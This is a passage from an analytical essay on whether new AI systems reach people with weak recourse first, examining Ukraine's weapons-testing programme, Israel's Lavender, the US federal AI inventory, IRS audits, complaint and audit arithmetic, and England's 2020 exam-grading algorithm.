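Compulsory iris scanning on a large scale reached refugees early. UNHCR's scheme began in 2002, whereas India began scanning its general population only in 2010 and the United States has never scanned its own. Other people had encountered these technologies before refugees and occupied populations did. Police had already fingerprinted suspects for a century, and in 2001 frequent flyers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport were paying for an iris scan that let them skip the passport queue. Those travellers had volunteered, though,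 and could go back to the queue if the scanner failed.

### Ukraine's invitation to developers

Ukraine seeks out companies that want to try new weapons on its front line. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed technology agency, launched a programme called Test in Ukraine. According to Ukrinform's *Ukraine invites foreign arms manufacturers to test their weapons*, a company could send its product, train the users online and wait for the troops to report back. About 45 foreign firms had applied by that August, according to DefenseMirror's *Some 45 Foreign Firms Apply To Test Weapons in Ukraine*, which lists AI products among the things they could test, along with drones and electronic warfare. By May 2026 hundreds of companies had applied and dozens were running tests, according to Kohanets's *Ukraine Emerges as Global Battlefield Lab for Next-Generation Drone Warfare*.

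A company needs a permit before it can run trials at a proving ground in near-combat conditions or let Ukrainians run them. Brave1 puts the company in touch with experienced soldiers, who recommend changes, and some firms also receive battlefield data. Occam Industries, a British start-up that makes AI software for drones, arrived with European-made systems that had done well in early tests but did not suit the front. Brave1 introduced the start-up to Ukrainian manufacturers, whose drones now run its software.

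Kohanets also reports that Ukrainian makers often update their drones every three months. A deputy defence minister could name only one Western company ready to work at that speed.

In 2026 Ukraine's government began to offer foreigners data as well as a testing ground. The first step came in January, when Brave1 opened a secure environment for training and testing AI models on battlefield data, according to CEPA's *Ukraine’s World-Beating Combat Library Opens for Business*. The government then opened such data to foreign partners. The Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield* presents this as an exchange in which partners get to train their models and Ukraine gets better autonomous systems sooner.

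Germany signed a data agreement with Ukraine in April, and Britain signed one in August (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Britain was the first foreign partner to get access to Avengers AI Labs, a platform with about five million labelled images and video frames. The UK government's *Joint Declaration of Intent* (2026) commits Britain and Ukraine to work on a "pilot-first basis", though it is not legally binding.

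The Ukrainian ministry anonymises the data and delays its release to protect soldiers. *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British firms must work inside a secure system and cannot download the images. Britain was inviting up to a dozen companies to propose uses, especially for drones that have lost their radio link or satellite navigation.

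Ukraine's government chose the test programme, expects to benefit from it and can end it, whereas nobody in Gaza consented to Lavender. But the government's consent does not mean that everyone affected has agreed. A conscript cannot easily refuse to use an unreliable robot, and nobody asks residents of front-line towns for their consent. These Ukrainians still have more recourse than people in Gaza, including the courts and the press, although martial law limits both.

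Ukraine learns quickly about errors that endanger its soldiers because the soldiers report them. If a drone loses its way or fails to recognise a tank, they tell the developer. If it mistakes a farmer in an occupied village for a Russian soldier, the farmer's family is behind enemy lines and has no contact with Brave1. A trial can therefore produce excellent feedback about missed targets and almost none about people wrongly targeted. Describing a whole country as having strong or weak recourse can be misleading, because recourse depends on whom an error harms and whether the operator has to listen to them.

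### Combat use as a sales argument

Weapons are easier to sell once they have been used in combat. The US Commerce Department's *Ukraine Country Commercial Guide* describes the war in Ukraine as "a rare chance to field-test weapons". In Rozouvan's *Ukrainian partnerships grow as strategic advantage for Europe*, an official of a British defence trade association says that companies will eventually have to explain why their technology is not in use in Ukraine. Ukraine is also using combat experience to sell its weapons, and OSW's *Build with Ukraine* (2026) reports that the country planned to open ten defence export hubs abroad by the end of 2026. Israel's arms exports reached nearly $15 billion in 2024, a record at the time, and its defence ministry credited the performance of Israeli weapons in combat.

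Buyers have good reason to value combat experience. Russian jamming is a harder test of a drone than anything most manufacturers could arrange at home, and Occam's first systems passed early tests but later proved unsuitable. Combat use can show that a product keeps working in mud and cold, that ordinary soldiers can operate it, and that it finds targets.

It reveals much less about how often the product picks out the wrong person. Ukraine's defence ministry has said that AI systems trained on Avengers data help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time, Antoniuk reports. That figure measures the share of real targets the systems help to find. A buyer would also need to know how many of the objects they flag are not targets, since a system that flagged everything would find 100 per cent of the enemy. The published lists of what the images contain include tanks, artillery,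 infantry and drones but not civilians, though the lists are incomplete.

Measuring wrongful strikes requires investigation on the ground. For *The Uncounted* (2017), the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in Iraq by the American-led coalition against Islamic State. They reported that one strike in five had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Those strikes did not depend on AI, but an army that fails to record most of the civilian deaths it causes cannot calculate how often its software errs.

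Counting the dead is harder still in Gaza. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, found that a strike on the Al-Taj building in Gaza City on 25 October 2023 killed at least 101 people, including 44 children. Early tolls were lower because many victims lay under the rubble. The Israeli army released a video of what it said were strikes on a Hamas tunnel. Even a complete list of the dead would not show whether an AI system had proposed the target, or whether the proposal was wrong.

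Abraham's *83% of those killed in Gaza are civilians, per Israel's own data* reports that a classified Israeli database counted about 8,900 militants killed as of May 2025, and infers that at least 83 per cent of the dead were civilians. The Forward objects that the database leaves out fighters whom Israel could not name and people who fought without belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, so the true share of civilians may be lower. The objection is sound, so 83 per cent should not be called a minimum. Whichever side is right, the civilian share does not measure Lavender's accuracy, because it includes both civilians who died beside an intended target and civilians whom the system had marked by mistake.

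### The military case for early use

Armies have a stronger case for using unfinished systems than welfare or immigration departments do. An enemy adapts, so a drone that works in spring may be useless by summer, and no peacetime exercise can reproduce this. People also die while armies wait for a finished system. Russian drones attack Ukrainian towns night after night, and an interceptor that brings down half of them now is much better than a perfect one two years later. The interceptor's target has nobody on board, so a mistake is less dangerous, although debris can still kill someone.

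Some of the Israeli officers defended Lavender on similar grounds. One said there was no time in war to build a full case against every target. The senior officer who described the 20-second check said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right about that soldier, but the army has not published an error rate for its older method, in which officers cross-checked the evidence on each person, so it is impossible to say whether Lavender was more or less accurate per target.

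But that method was slow, which limited the number of people it could harm. If officers approve 50 targets and get 10 per cent wrong, they endanger five people by mistake. A machine with half that error rate that proposes 10,000 targets endangers 500. RUSI concludes that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had more to do with speed than with accuracy, and the officers' accounts of superiors shouting for more targets support this.

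Lack of time is also a weaker excuse than it seems. Two weeks into the war, the army found enough staff to check several hundred names by hand. It could have repeated the check whenever officers lowered the threshold, and assigned a second team to investigate a sample of the bombed houses.

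## Whether weak recourse explains the order

Most of the evidence about AI in welfare offices, asylum systems, prisons and Gaza comes from people who chose to investigate those settings, and they found serious failures that would otherwise have gone unreported. But an organisation that works with refugees will collect cases about refugees, whatever is happening to bank customers. To find out who encounters new systems first, and whether weak recourse is the reason, we need evidence that wasn't gathered to support a particular answer.

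### How a list of cases can mislead

In a hypothetical country, 30 per cent of people have weak recourse. Agencies and companies introduce 100 new AI systems, 30 first among these people and 70 first among everyone else, so each group gets its proportional share. One system in five fails, regardless of which group gets it first. Advocates for people with weak recourse hear about nearly all the failures in that group and hardly any of the others.

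| | Started with people with weak recourse | Started with others | Share that started with weak recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new systems | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Systems that failed | 6 | 14 | 30% |
| Failures on the advocates' list | 5 | 1 | 83% |

Every case on the advocates' list is true, and anyone who reads only the list will see a strong pattern that does not exist.

A list can also err in the other direction. A technology magazine's list of failures would be full of chatbots and cars. Some systems are left off every list because the people affected don't know about them, as might have happened with the Home Office's visa tool if inspectors had not described it. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than the cases suggest, and the only way to find out is to count the systems that worked as well.

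*Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) applies the claim to a whole country, concluding that developers treat Indians as "petri dishes for intrusive models" and give them poor recourse. The conclusion draws on a review of Indian AI deployments and interviews with 36 researchers, lawyers and activists, all with at least ten years' experience of working with marginalised communities or on social justice. These experts had little reason to keep track of people outside the groups they worked with. Another of the paper's findings counts against the claim, because models in India tend to fit people with rich digital records, typically middle-class men, and leave out the half of the population without internet access.

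Researchers who aren't defending any group can run into the same problem. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, compared 30 American cases and found that federal agencies mostly use AI for control, while cities mostly use it to provide services. But he selected the cases and did not intend them to be representative. He classes five of the ten federal cases as control, four as support and one as mixed. One of the five control cases is a Postal Service system that sorts mail and finds lost parcels.

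### The US federal inventory

The closest thing to a full count is the US federal inventory of AI uses, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) compiles from agencies' answers to a questionnaire. Das and colleagues counted 710 entries for 2023, 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025. Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in its use of AI, because it began to include research projects, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

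Much of the federal government's AI is not used to judge people. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a rebuilt version of OMB's file, lists 758 uses in science, the largest category, compared with 285 in law enforcement and 56 in benefits processing. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump set off a surge of AI in the federal government* (2026) counts eight uses that concern whales and dolphins.

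The 445 high-impact uses are more relevant. Nearly half of them, 215, belong to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics puts the Justice Department second with 114, followed by Homeland Security with 55, Energy with 29 and the Social Security Administration with 9.

Veterans have about as much political voice as any group that depends on the American government. Both houses of Congress have committees devoted to them, veterans' organisations help them with claims for free, and a special federal court hears their appeals over benefits. If agencies reserved their riskiest AI for people who could not challenge it, the Department of Veterans Affairs should be among the agencies that use it least.

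However, the VA also runs the country's largest hospital system, and medical mistakes can easily injure people. Its high-impact uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams. Only 90 of the VA's high-impact uses were deployed in April 2026, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Justice and Homeland Security still have 169 high-impact uses between them, including risk scores for prisoners and a face-matching app for immigration officers. The inventory is therefore good evidence against the idea that government reserves high-stakes AI for people with weak recourse, but it doesn't show that these people are subject to less than their share of it.

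Agencies also apply the high-impact label themselves, and unevenly. The Department of Health and Human Services gave it to two of its 447 AI uses. The Energy Department gave it to two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant and later removed it. Homeland Security decided that a Palantir tool for finding people to deport is not high-impact because, FedScoop reports, it produces only addresses. That description of the output is accurate, but it leaves out how officers use the addresses.

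Das and colleagues examined how stable the label is. Entries have no permanent identifier, so the researchers had to work out which 2024 and 2025 entries described the same system. They first paired entries from the same agency whose titles matched exactly or began with the same long phrase, which gave 1,162 matches. For the rest, a program scored possible pairs on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and offices and proposed the best match for each entry. One author reviewed 186 proposals and accepted 170, bringing the total to 1,332 matched uses.

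Agencies had classed 272 of these as affecting rights or safety in 2024. By 2025, 44 of the 272, about one in six, had left the high-impact category, so agencies no longer had to answer the questions about safeguards for them. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to "not high-impact", which requires no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) used a simpler matching by agency and name and found 32 downgrades among 207 uses, almost the same proportion. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department tools for law enforcement.

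In the figures from Das and colleagues, 24 of the 102 uses that agencies had said affected rights but not safety left the category, compared with 14 of the 153 said to affect both. Das and colleagues do not make this comparison themselves. Policing tools probably fall mostly into the first group and medical systems into the second, so agencies may be more willing to drop scrutiny when a mistake would affect only someone's rights than when it could also injure them. The evidence for this is weak, because uses said to affect safety alone left at an even higher rate, though there were only 17 of them.

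The inventory is much less useful for establishing the order of deployment. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to report when their own use or pilot began, but the same type of system may have been in use elsewhere years earlier. Agencies can drop a retired use after reporting it once, so early failures disappear from the record. The inventory also has gaps where it should cover the people the claim is about. The questionnaire does not ask which group a system affects. The Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt, so war zones are missing altogether. Homeland Security initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

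MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025* reports that law enforcement accounts for about 62 per cent of the Justice Department's deployed AI uses, while most of its pilots and planned uses are for administration and IT. The department seems to have used AI on suspects and prisoners before using it on its own paperwork. But face recognition and risk scores are older than the chatbots that now handle paperwork, so the sequence may only reflect when each technology became available.

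If people with influence get bad systems stopped early, the inventory should show more abandoned projects among the systems that affect them. MeriTalk reports that the VA retired 72 of its 367 uses, or 20 per cent. The rate across the government was about 9 per cent. The VA's higher rate fits this explanation, but agencies don't have to say why a use ended, and the VA may have been tidying its list.

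### Where the public or the well-off went first

Facial age estimation is the clearest counter-example, because both groups are in the same country and the dates are known. Pornography sites in Britain have had to check visitors' ages since July 2025, and a face scan is one of the usual methods. The Home Office does not plan to use the technology on asylum seekers until 2027, about two years after it reached ordinary internet users. Errors also have much milder consequences for internet users, since an adult whom the software takes for 17 can usually show identification instead.

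Chatbots spread in a similar order. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and Pew surveys found that graduates were more likely than other Americans to have tried it. By the time the Home Office began testing a language model on asylum interviews in 2024, office workers had been using such models to summarise their own documents for more than a year.

American regulators approved software for spotting possible tumours in mammograms in 1998, and doctors used it on patients who could sue them for malpractice. Waymo opened its driverless taxis to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, one of the richest cities in the country. Passengers chose to ride in the taxis, although pedestrians had no choice about sharing the streets with them.

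Uber's self-driving car tests fit the claim better, as a documented case of a developer going where it expected less resistance. In December 2016 California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had no testing permit, and Uber moved them to Arizona, whose governor had promised light regulation. In March 2018 one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, a homeless woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. Choosing a place with weak rules is different from choosing people with weak recourse, though, since Arizonans can sue and Herzberg's family soon reached a settlement.

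Most of these systems are products or services, which companies tend to offer first to people who can pay. Systems that judge people are harder to order because many have no second group to compare. Nobody could have tried PATTERN, the US prison risk score, on bank customers, or tested asylum summaries on people who had not claimed asylum. In such cases the people with weak recourse come first by definition, so we can't infer from the order why an agency built the system.

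If we compare broader types of system, whether people with weak recourse came first depends on how broad the types are. Illinois used a statistical score in parole decisions in the 1930s, about 25 years before American lenders were scoring loan applicants, so prisoners came before borrowers. But life insurers had been rating their applicants with a points system since early in the twentieth century, and people who bought life insurance were not poor.

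### Other explanations

Even if people with weak recourse encounter some kinds of AI systems early, weak recourse might not be the reason, because these groups differ from other people in several other ways.

People with weak recourse tend to depend on offices with very heavy caseloads. If caseload determines where AI is deployed first, new systems should appear wherever an office makes large numbers of similar decisions, however well protected the people are. They often do. Dedyaev describes a US patent office pilot in which AI searches for earlier inventions, and patent applicants usually have lawyers. He also describes a border service that had matched the faces of more than 540 million travellers, many of them on business or on holiday. But caseload doesn't explain the Home Office's age checks well, because they concern only about 6,000 people a year.

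Agencies also hold a lot of data on these groups. If that explains the order, we should see early systems for bank customers as well as prisoners, and late ones for people with few records. Securus's model of prison phone calls and banks' fraud detection fit this well, but early systems for asylum seekers who arrive without documents do not. This explanation is hard to separate from weak recourse, though, since welfare agencies and prisons have so much data partly because nobody could refuse to provide it.

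People who cannot switch providers are another obvious choice for an untested system. Taxpayers cannot switch tax authorities, but they have good rights of appeal. They should encounter new systems as early as benefit claimants do if being unable to leave is enough, but later if weak legal rights are what matters.

If budget pressure explains the order, systems should arrive after cuts and go to the tasks that use the most staff time, including internal ones that affect no outsider. Agencies do describe their reasons this way. In a keyword search of 2,821 statements about the benefits of federal AI uses, Das and colleagues found words about efficiency in 45 per cent and words about equity or fairness in 0.5 per cent. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, a Pentagon official described how a team of four used AI to finish a mandatory report after losing the help of about 20 contractors. The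 contractors lost work, but the report was not a decision about anyone with weak recourse.

Finally, voters may want the government to be strict with some groups. This would explain which groups get harsh systems better than it explains which groups get systems early, and it predicts different treatment for groups with similar legal rights. The VA is considering a system to help veterans find and claim benefits, while Rotterdam built one to find people receiving benefits they weren't entitled to. Both groups receive public money and can appeal, so the popularity of veterans explains the contrast better than recourse does.

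To show that recourse matters separately, we would need evidence that protecting people discourages agencies from using a system on them. GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, found that officials at 10 of 12 agencies thought existing federal policy, such as data privacy policy, could be an obstacle to adopting generative AI. If rules slow adoption, weaker rules should speed it up, but these officials were talking about rules that apply to their whole agency, and nothing suggests that they looked for people with fewer rights. The Robodebt minute, which listed the shifted burden of proof as a feature, is closer to the evidence we need. Even there, officials were only choosing a method to use on people they already dealt with.

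### Tax audits of poor and rich Americans

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) offers a better comparison because it checks poor and rich people under the same law. Low-paid workers, mostly those with children, can claim the earned income tax credit (EITC), which the IRS pays out even to people who owe no tax. EITC claimants and millionaires who disagree with an audit can both appeal within the IRS and then go to the Tax Court before paying.

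In practice, a millionaire has an accountant and can wait, but a claimant usually has to deal with the audit alone and by post, often while the IRS holds back a refund that the family needs.

Around 1969, the IRS began using a computer score to choose which returns to audit. Congress created the earned income tax credit in 1975, so taxpayers in general were subject to automated selection before credit claimants were. This order is evidence against the claim that weak recourse explains which groups face automated systems first.

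The audit rate for millionaires fell by 61 per cent between 2010 and 2018, according to a Center on Budget and Policy Priorities figure cited in Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Staffing explains much of this. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports that the IRS lost 15 per cent of the examiners who audit by post but a larger share of those with specialised expertise. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* says that an average audit of an Earned Income Tax Credit claimant takes about five hours, and that high-income returns are far more complex. An agency short of specialists will do more of the audits its remaining staff can handle.

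The IRS also has a reason to check the credit. According to the same source, 32 per cent of payments were improper in 2022, though many of these resulted from confusion about complicated rules.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. The IRS does not record race, so the estimate relies on inferring it statistically. The paper finds that an important cause is the difference in audit rates between Black and other claimants of the credit. Nonprofit Quarterly reports that Black taxpayers make 21 per cent of claims for the credit but face 43 per cent of the audits of it, which means that the IRS audits them at nearly three times the rate of other claimants.

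Elzayn and colleagues trace much of this gap to the IRS's policy of giving priority to people who may have claimed too much in refundable credits over people who may have underpaid tax in other ways. For example, one claimant might have a 60 per cent chance of having wrongly claimed $2,000 for a child, so an audit would recover $1,200 on average. Another might have a 30 per cent chance of having hidden business income worth $6,000 in tax, so an audit would recover $1,800 on average. A system that targets wrongly claimed credits would pick the first claimant, even though auditing the second would recover more. The study found that targeting all underreported tax would detect more of it and reduce the share of audited taxpayers who are Black, without changing the number of claimants audited. But each audit would cost more, because examiners would have to go through business records.

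At first sight, budget pressure explains this better than weak recourse does. The IRS did not know which claimants were Black, so it could not have singled them out for their weaker recourse, and it chose the cheap method.

But these audits are cheap partly because claimants have weak recourse. An audit by post is quick partly because many claimants give up or never reply. A 2007 study by the National Taxpayer Advocate, the IRS's internal ombudsman, found that claimants with a representative were nearly twice as likely to keep the credit, although people with stronger cases may also be more likely to get help. If every claimant had a representative, the audits would take longer and the IRS would have less reason to prefer them. Because auditing people who cannot fight back costs less, an agency can end up targeting them even if no official wants it to.

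Later events suggest that money and publicity also matter. In September 2023, after Congress had given the IRS extra funding and the racial figures had become public, the agency said it would substantially reduce postal audits of the credit, even though claimants had gained no new rights. Congress has since taken back much of the money, and the IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. If budgets are the main cause, its audits should now be shifting back towards poorer people.

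### A narrower claim

The evidence does not support the claim that new AI systems generally go first to people with weak recourse. Ordinary or well-off people were the first to use chatbots and driverless taxis, and the first to have websites estimate their ages. They were also early subjects of credit scores and tax audit scores.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim about systems that judge or police people. In such systems, governments often use cheaper and harsher methods on people who are less able to contest the results, partly because an agency faces fewer consequences for its mistakes when recourse is weak. The tax audits support this fairly well, and so does Australia's decision to drop the time limit on suing for welfare debts but not other debts. Neither is evidence about which groups are subjected to these systems first. Some systems are used first on prisoners and asylum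 seekers, but mainly because those systems have no use outside prisons and asylum offices.

The boundary between judging people and serving them is also unclear. For example, an airport face scan is a convenience for travellers but becomes a police check when it fails to recognise someone. The federal inventory could provide a much better test if OMB asked agencies which people each system affects and kept entries for retired systems. Researchers could then compare when an agency first used similar systems on different groups and see which it later abandoned.

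## How failures come to light when people cannot complain

Mistakes in new AI systems could stay hidden longer when the people affected have little recourse, even if the systems reach them no earlier than anyone else. An operator can learn of an error in at least seven ways, and only some of them require the person harmed to act.

| Channel | What it needs | Does it depend on recourse? |
|---|---|---|
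| Complaints | Someone who notices the error and thinks complaining is safe and worthwhile | Yes |
| Appeals | Notice, reasons, a right of appeal and time to use it | Yes |
| Lawsuits | Standing, and a lawyer or organisation willing to sue | Mostly, though a group can sometimes challenge a whole system |
| Staff | Time to look, and a manager who wants to hear | No |
| Journalists and researchers | Documents, data or people willing to talk | Partly |
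| Auditors | Access to cases, and the power to look | No |
| Outcome data | Records of what happened afterwards | No, but some decisions prevent the outcome |

*Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated systems that public bodies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused, cancelled or banned. Many of these decisions had several causes. Officials' own doubts about whether the system worked contributed to 31 of them, criticism or protest by civil society groups to 26, media investigations to 24, legal action to 19 and critical reviews by government bodies to 12. Nine of the 19 legal actions were city councils' bans on facial recognition or predictive policing, so no more than ten involved a lawsuit or a formal complaint.

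This list has no separate category for individual complaints and appeals, although they probably prompted some of the other causes, since a journalist's story often starts with somebody who complained without result. The 31 cases of official doubt are evidence that operators can discover faults without much outside help. But officials judge a system against their own aims, so one that wrongly accuses people and brings in money, as Robodebt did, can look effective for years.

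Channels that don't depend on complaints from the people affected can still fail. Home Office caseworkers, for example, rarely reported bad asylum summaries. In France, a welfare caseworker told the digital rights researcher Soizic Pénicaud that her only advice to people in difficulty was "there's nothing you can do, it's the algorithm's fault". AlgorithmWatch's *The algorithmic administration* describes how Pénicaud and several organisations obtained the algorithm's details through freedom of information requests in November 2023. They analysed it and found that it treated disabled people, single mothers and poorer people as potential fraud risks.

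This came out without any claimant appealing, but the researchers needed an information law that the agency would obey. According to Open Rights Group's *New report*, British immigration officials routinely cite national security to refuse information requests, and in at least one case the authorities pressed a researcher to withdraw published findings. Sambasivan and colleagues attribute American bans on facial recognition partly to public data, information laws, responsive companies and active media, and argue that India lacks much of this. Journalists and researchers can therefore make up for weak recourse far better in some countries than in others.

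### What the operator sees

A simple formula gives the number of errors that an operator learns of through complaints:

upheld complaints = cases × error rate × share of wronged people who complain × share of their complaints upheld

If 9 per cent of 10,000 decisions are wrong, there are 900 errors. If 30 per cent of the people wronged complain and the operator or a tribunal upholds half of their complaints, the operator sees 135 of those errors. If only 2 per cent complain and a fifth of them succeed, it sees about four.

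| | Wrong decisions | Complaints | Upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger recourse, 9% error rate | 900 | 270 | 135 |
| Weaker recourse, 9% error rate | 900 | 18 | 4 |
| Stronger recourse, 0.24% error rate | 24 | 7 | 4 |

An operator that counts upheld complaints cannot tell the systems in the last two rows apart, though one makes nearly 40 times as many mistakes as the other. The operator could estimate the number of mistakes if it knew what share of wronged people complain and what share of their complaints are upheld. In the second row, each upheld complaint corresponds to 250 wrong decisions. But a count that small varies a lot by chance. If the expected number of upheld complaints is about four, the actual number will usually fall between one and eight, which would imply anything from 250 to 2,000 wrong decisions.

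Complaints also reveal errors in only one direction. Someone who wrongly receives a visa or a benefit has no reason to appeal.

The complaint and success rates in the table are illustrative. Real ones are hard to find because calculating them requires knowing how many people the operator has wronged. Appeals against American health insurers give some idea. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that cover mostly older people under a public programme and require advance approval for some treatments. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of refusals in 2024, and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part. At those rates, the operator in the example would see about 84 of its 900 errors.

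The formula uses the share of wronged people who appeal, but KFF reports appeals as a share of all refusals. The two shares are equal only if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. If they were wrong less often, more than 11.5 per cent of the wronged patients appealed.

Michigan's MiDAS system allows a firmer estimate for benefit claimants, because the state later reversed about 44,000 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. Even if all the nearly 5,000 appeals in other cases were justified, only about 10 per cent of the people wrongly accused had appealed. A 30 per cent complaint rate therefore looks optimistic even for people with formal rights. It is harder to say whether 2 per cent is realistic for asylum seekers or prisoners.

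Appeal success rates also vary between groups, but they don't closely track wealth. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that insurers reversed 67 per cent of the refusals that Medicare Advantage patients appealed, compared with 47 per cent in managed care plans under Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in plans bought on the public insurance marketplaces. A low success rate may mean that the appeals process is unfair, or that the original decisions were better.

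### The arithmetic of a random audit

An operator can avoid depending on complaints by drawing cases at random and checking them. If a share *p* of decisions is wrong, the chance that one randomly chosen decision is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one error, the operator needs a sample large enough to bring that figure down to 0.05 or less. This gives

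*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

At a 9 per cent error rate, *n* is 31.8, so the operator has to check 32 cases, and at 1 per cent it has to check 299. Dividing three by the error rate gives the approximate number.

How much work this takes depends on the time needed for each case. AlgorithmWatch describes a Danish software error that cut many people's benefits and forced municipalities to check every case by hand, at 30 minutes to three hours each. At that pace, one person could check 32 cases in 16 to 96 hours, or 299 cases in about 150 to 900 hours. The larger check would be a lot of work for a small office but not for an agency making tens of thousands of decisions.

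An operator learns little from finding one error, since almost every system makes some. A sample of 32 is most useful when it contains no errors, because the operator can then be about 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 9 per cent. If the sample contains three errors, the best estimate is 9.4 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 25 per cent.

Estimating the error rate takes a larger sample because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. The 95 per cent margin is roughly 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the error rate and *n* is the number of cases checked. The operator needs about 790 cases to measure a 9 per cent rate to within two percentage points, and four times as many to halve that margin. Comparing groups takes even more cases than the first estimate. An auditor would have to check about 1,600 men and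 1,600 women to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 9 per cent for men and 12 per cent for women.

These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. If 9 per cent of cases contain an error, an auditor who misses half the errors needs to check 66 cases instead of 32 to have the same chance of finding one. An auditor who reads only the summary that misled the caseworker might find none, however large the sample.

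### Outcomes that nobody sees

Sometimes even a careful auditor cannot tell whether a decision was wrong, because the decision prevented the event that would have shown it. Officials who detain a man because a model predicts he will abscond never find out whether he would have turned up to his hearing.

Suppose officials use a model to score 1,000 people on their risk of disappearing before a hearing. They detain the 200 with the highest scores, 100 of whom would have attended every hearing, and release the other 800, 40 of whom disappear. The records will show 40 mistakes, all of them releases. The 100 unnecessary detentions will look like successes or go unnoticed. An official who tries to learn from those records will conclude that the model is too lenient and lower the threshold for detention.

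Deportation hides mistakes in a different way. If officials wrongly refuse a woman asylum and police arrest her when she returns to her country, somebody could observe that the officials were wrong to predict she would be safe. But governments rarely check what happens to the people they deport, so their records usually end with the flight. She may be unable to contact a lawyer, and the official who misjudged the danger may never hear of her arrest.

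Banks have a milder version of this problem, since they cannot see whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. Some lend to a small random group of applicants they would normally refuse and track what happens. Immigration agencies could similarly leave ankle tags off a small random group of people they would normally tag. For detention, they could compare the results of officials who release many people with those of stricter officials, provided that both handle similar cases. Without such a comparison, an audit can establish whether the evidence in the file supported a decision, but not whether the prediction was true.

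### The exam grades of 2020

On 18 March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of Covid-19, although the exams regulator, Ofqual, had advised holding them with social distancing. Ministers then directed Ofqual to produce grades whose overall distribution was similar to that of other years, and an algorithm gave students their grades.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* explains the method. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got and ranked the students in each subject. For each school, the model took the distribution of grades in that subject in recent years and adjusted it if that year's students had done better or worse in previous exams than earlier students. It then assigned the grades in the adjusted distribution to students in rank order.

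If a school has 20 history students, about 5 per cent of its past history students got an A, and this year's group is about as able as earlier ones, the model predicts one A. Even if the teacher thinks five students deserve an A, the first-ranked student gets one and the next four get a B or lower. Their own work affects their grades only through the ranking. At a school where no history student has ever got an A, even the best student would probably miss out.

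Ofqual thought it needed a model because teachers were too generous. Their estimates would have raised the share of A-levels graded A or A* to 37.7 per cent, from about 25 per cent in 2019. When Ofqual tested the model on the 2019 results, it found that 68 per cent of history students and 61 per cent of maths students got exactly the right grade. Ofqual compared this with ordinary marking, in which examiners often disagree by enough to change a grade. But the test assumed that the rankings were correct, so the model was probably less accurate in 2020.

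Students received their A-level results on 13 August. The model had lowered 39 per cent of the teachers' grades, or about 281,000, including about 25,000 by two grades or more. It raised only about 2 per cent. Where classes were very small, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades because the statistics were too weak, and this mostly helped private schools. The proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from 2019, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

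Opposition had begun before the results came out, and Scotland had just scrapped a similar system. On 12 August, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student in Ealing, west London, wrote to demand a better appeal route, according to Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020). On 14 August they sent the formal letter that precedes a lawsuit, according to Leigh Day's *Government announces u-turn over A-level grading* (2020). A petition attracted about 250,000 signatures, according to ITPro's *UK gov's "unfair" A-Level algorithm faces several legal challenges*.

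Auditors were slower. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020) had said that its role did not include regulating how public bodies use models. The day after the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked it to conduct a formal review, and it later did.

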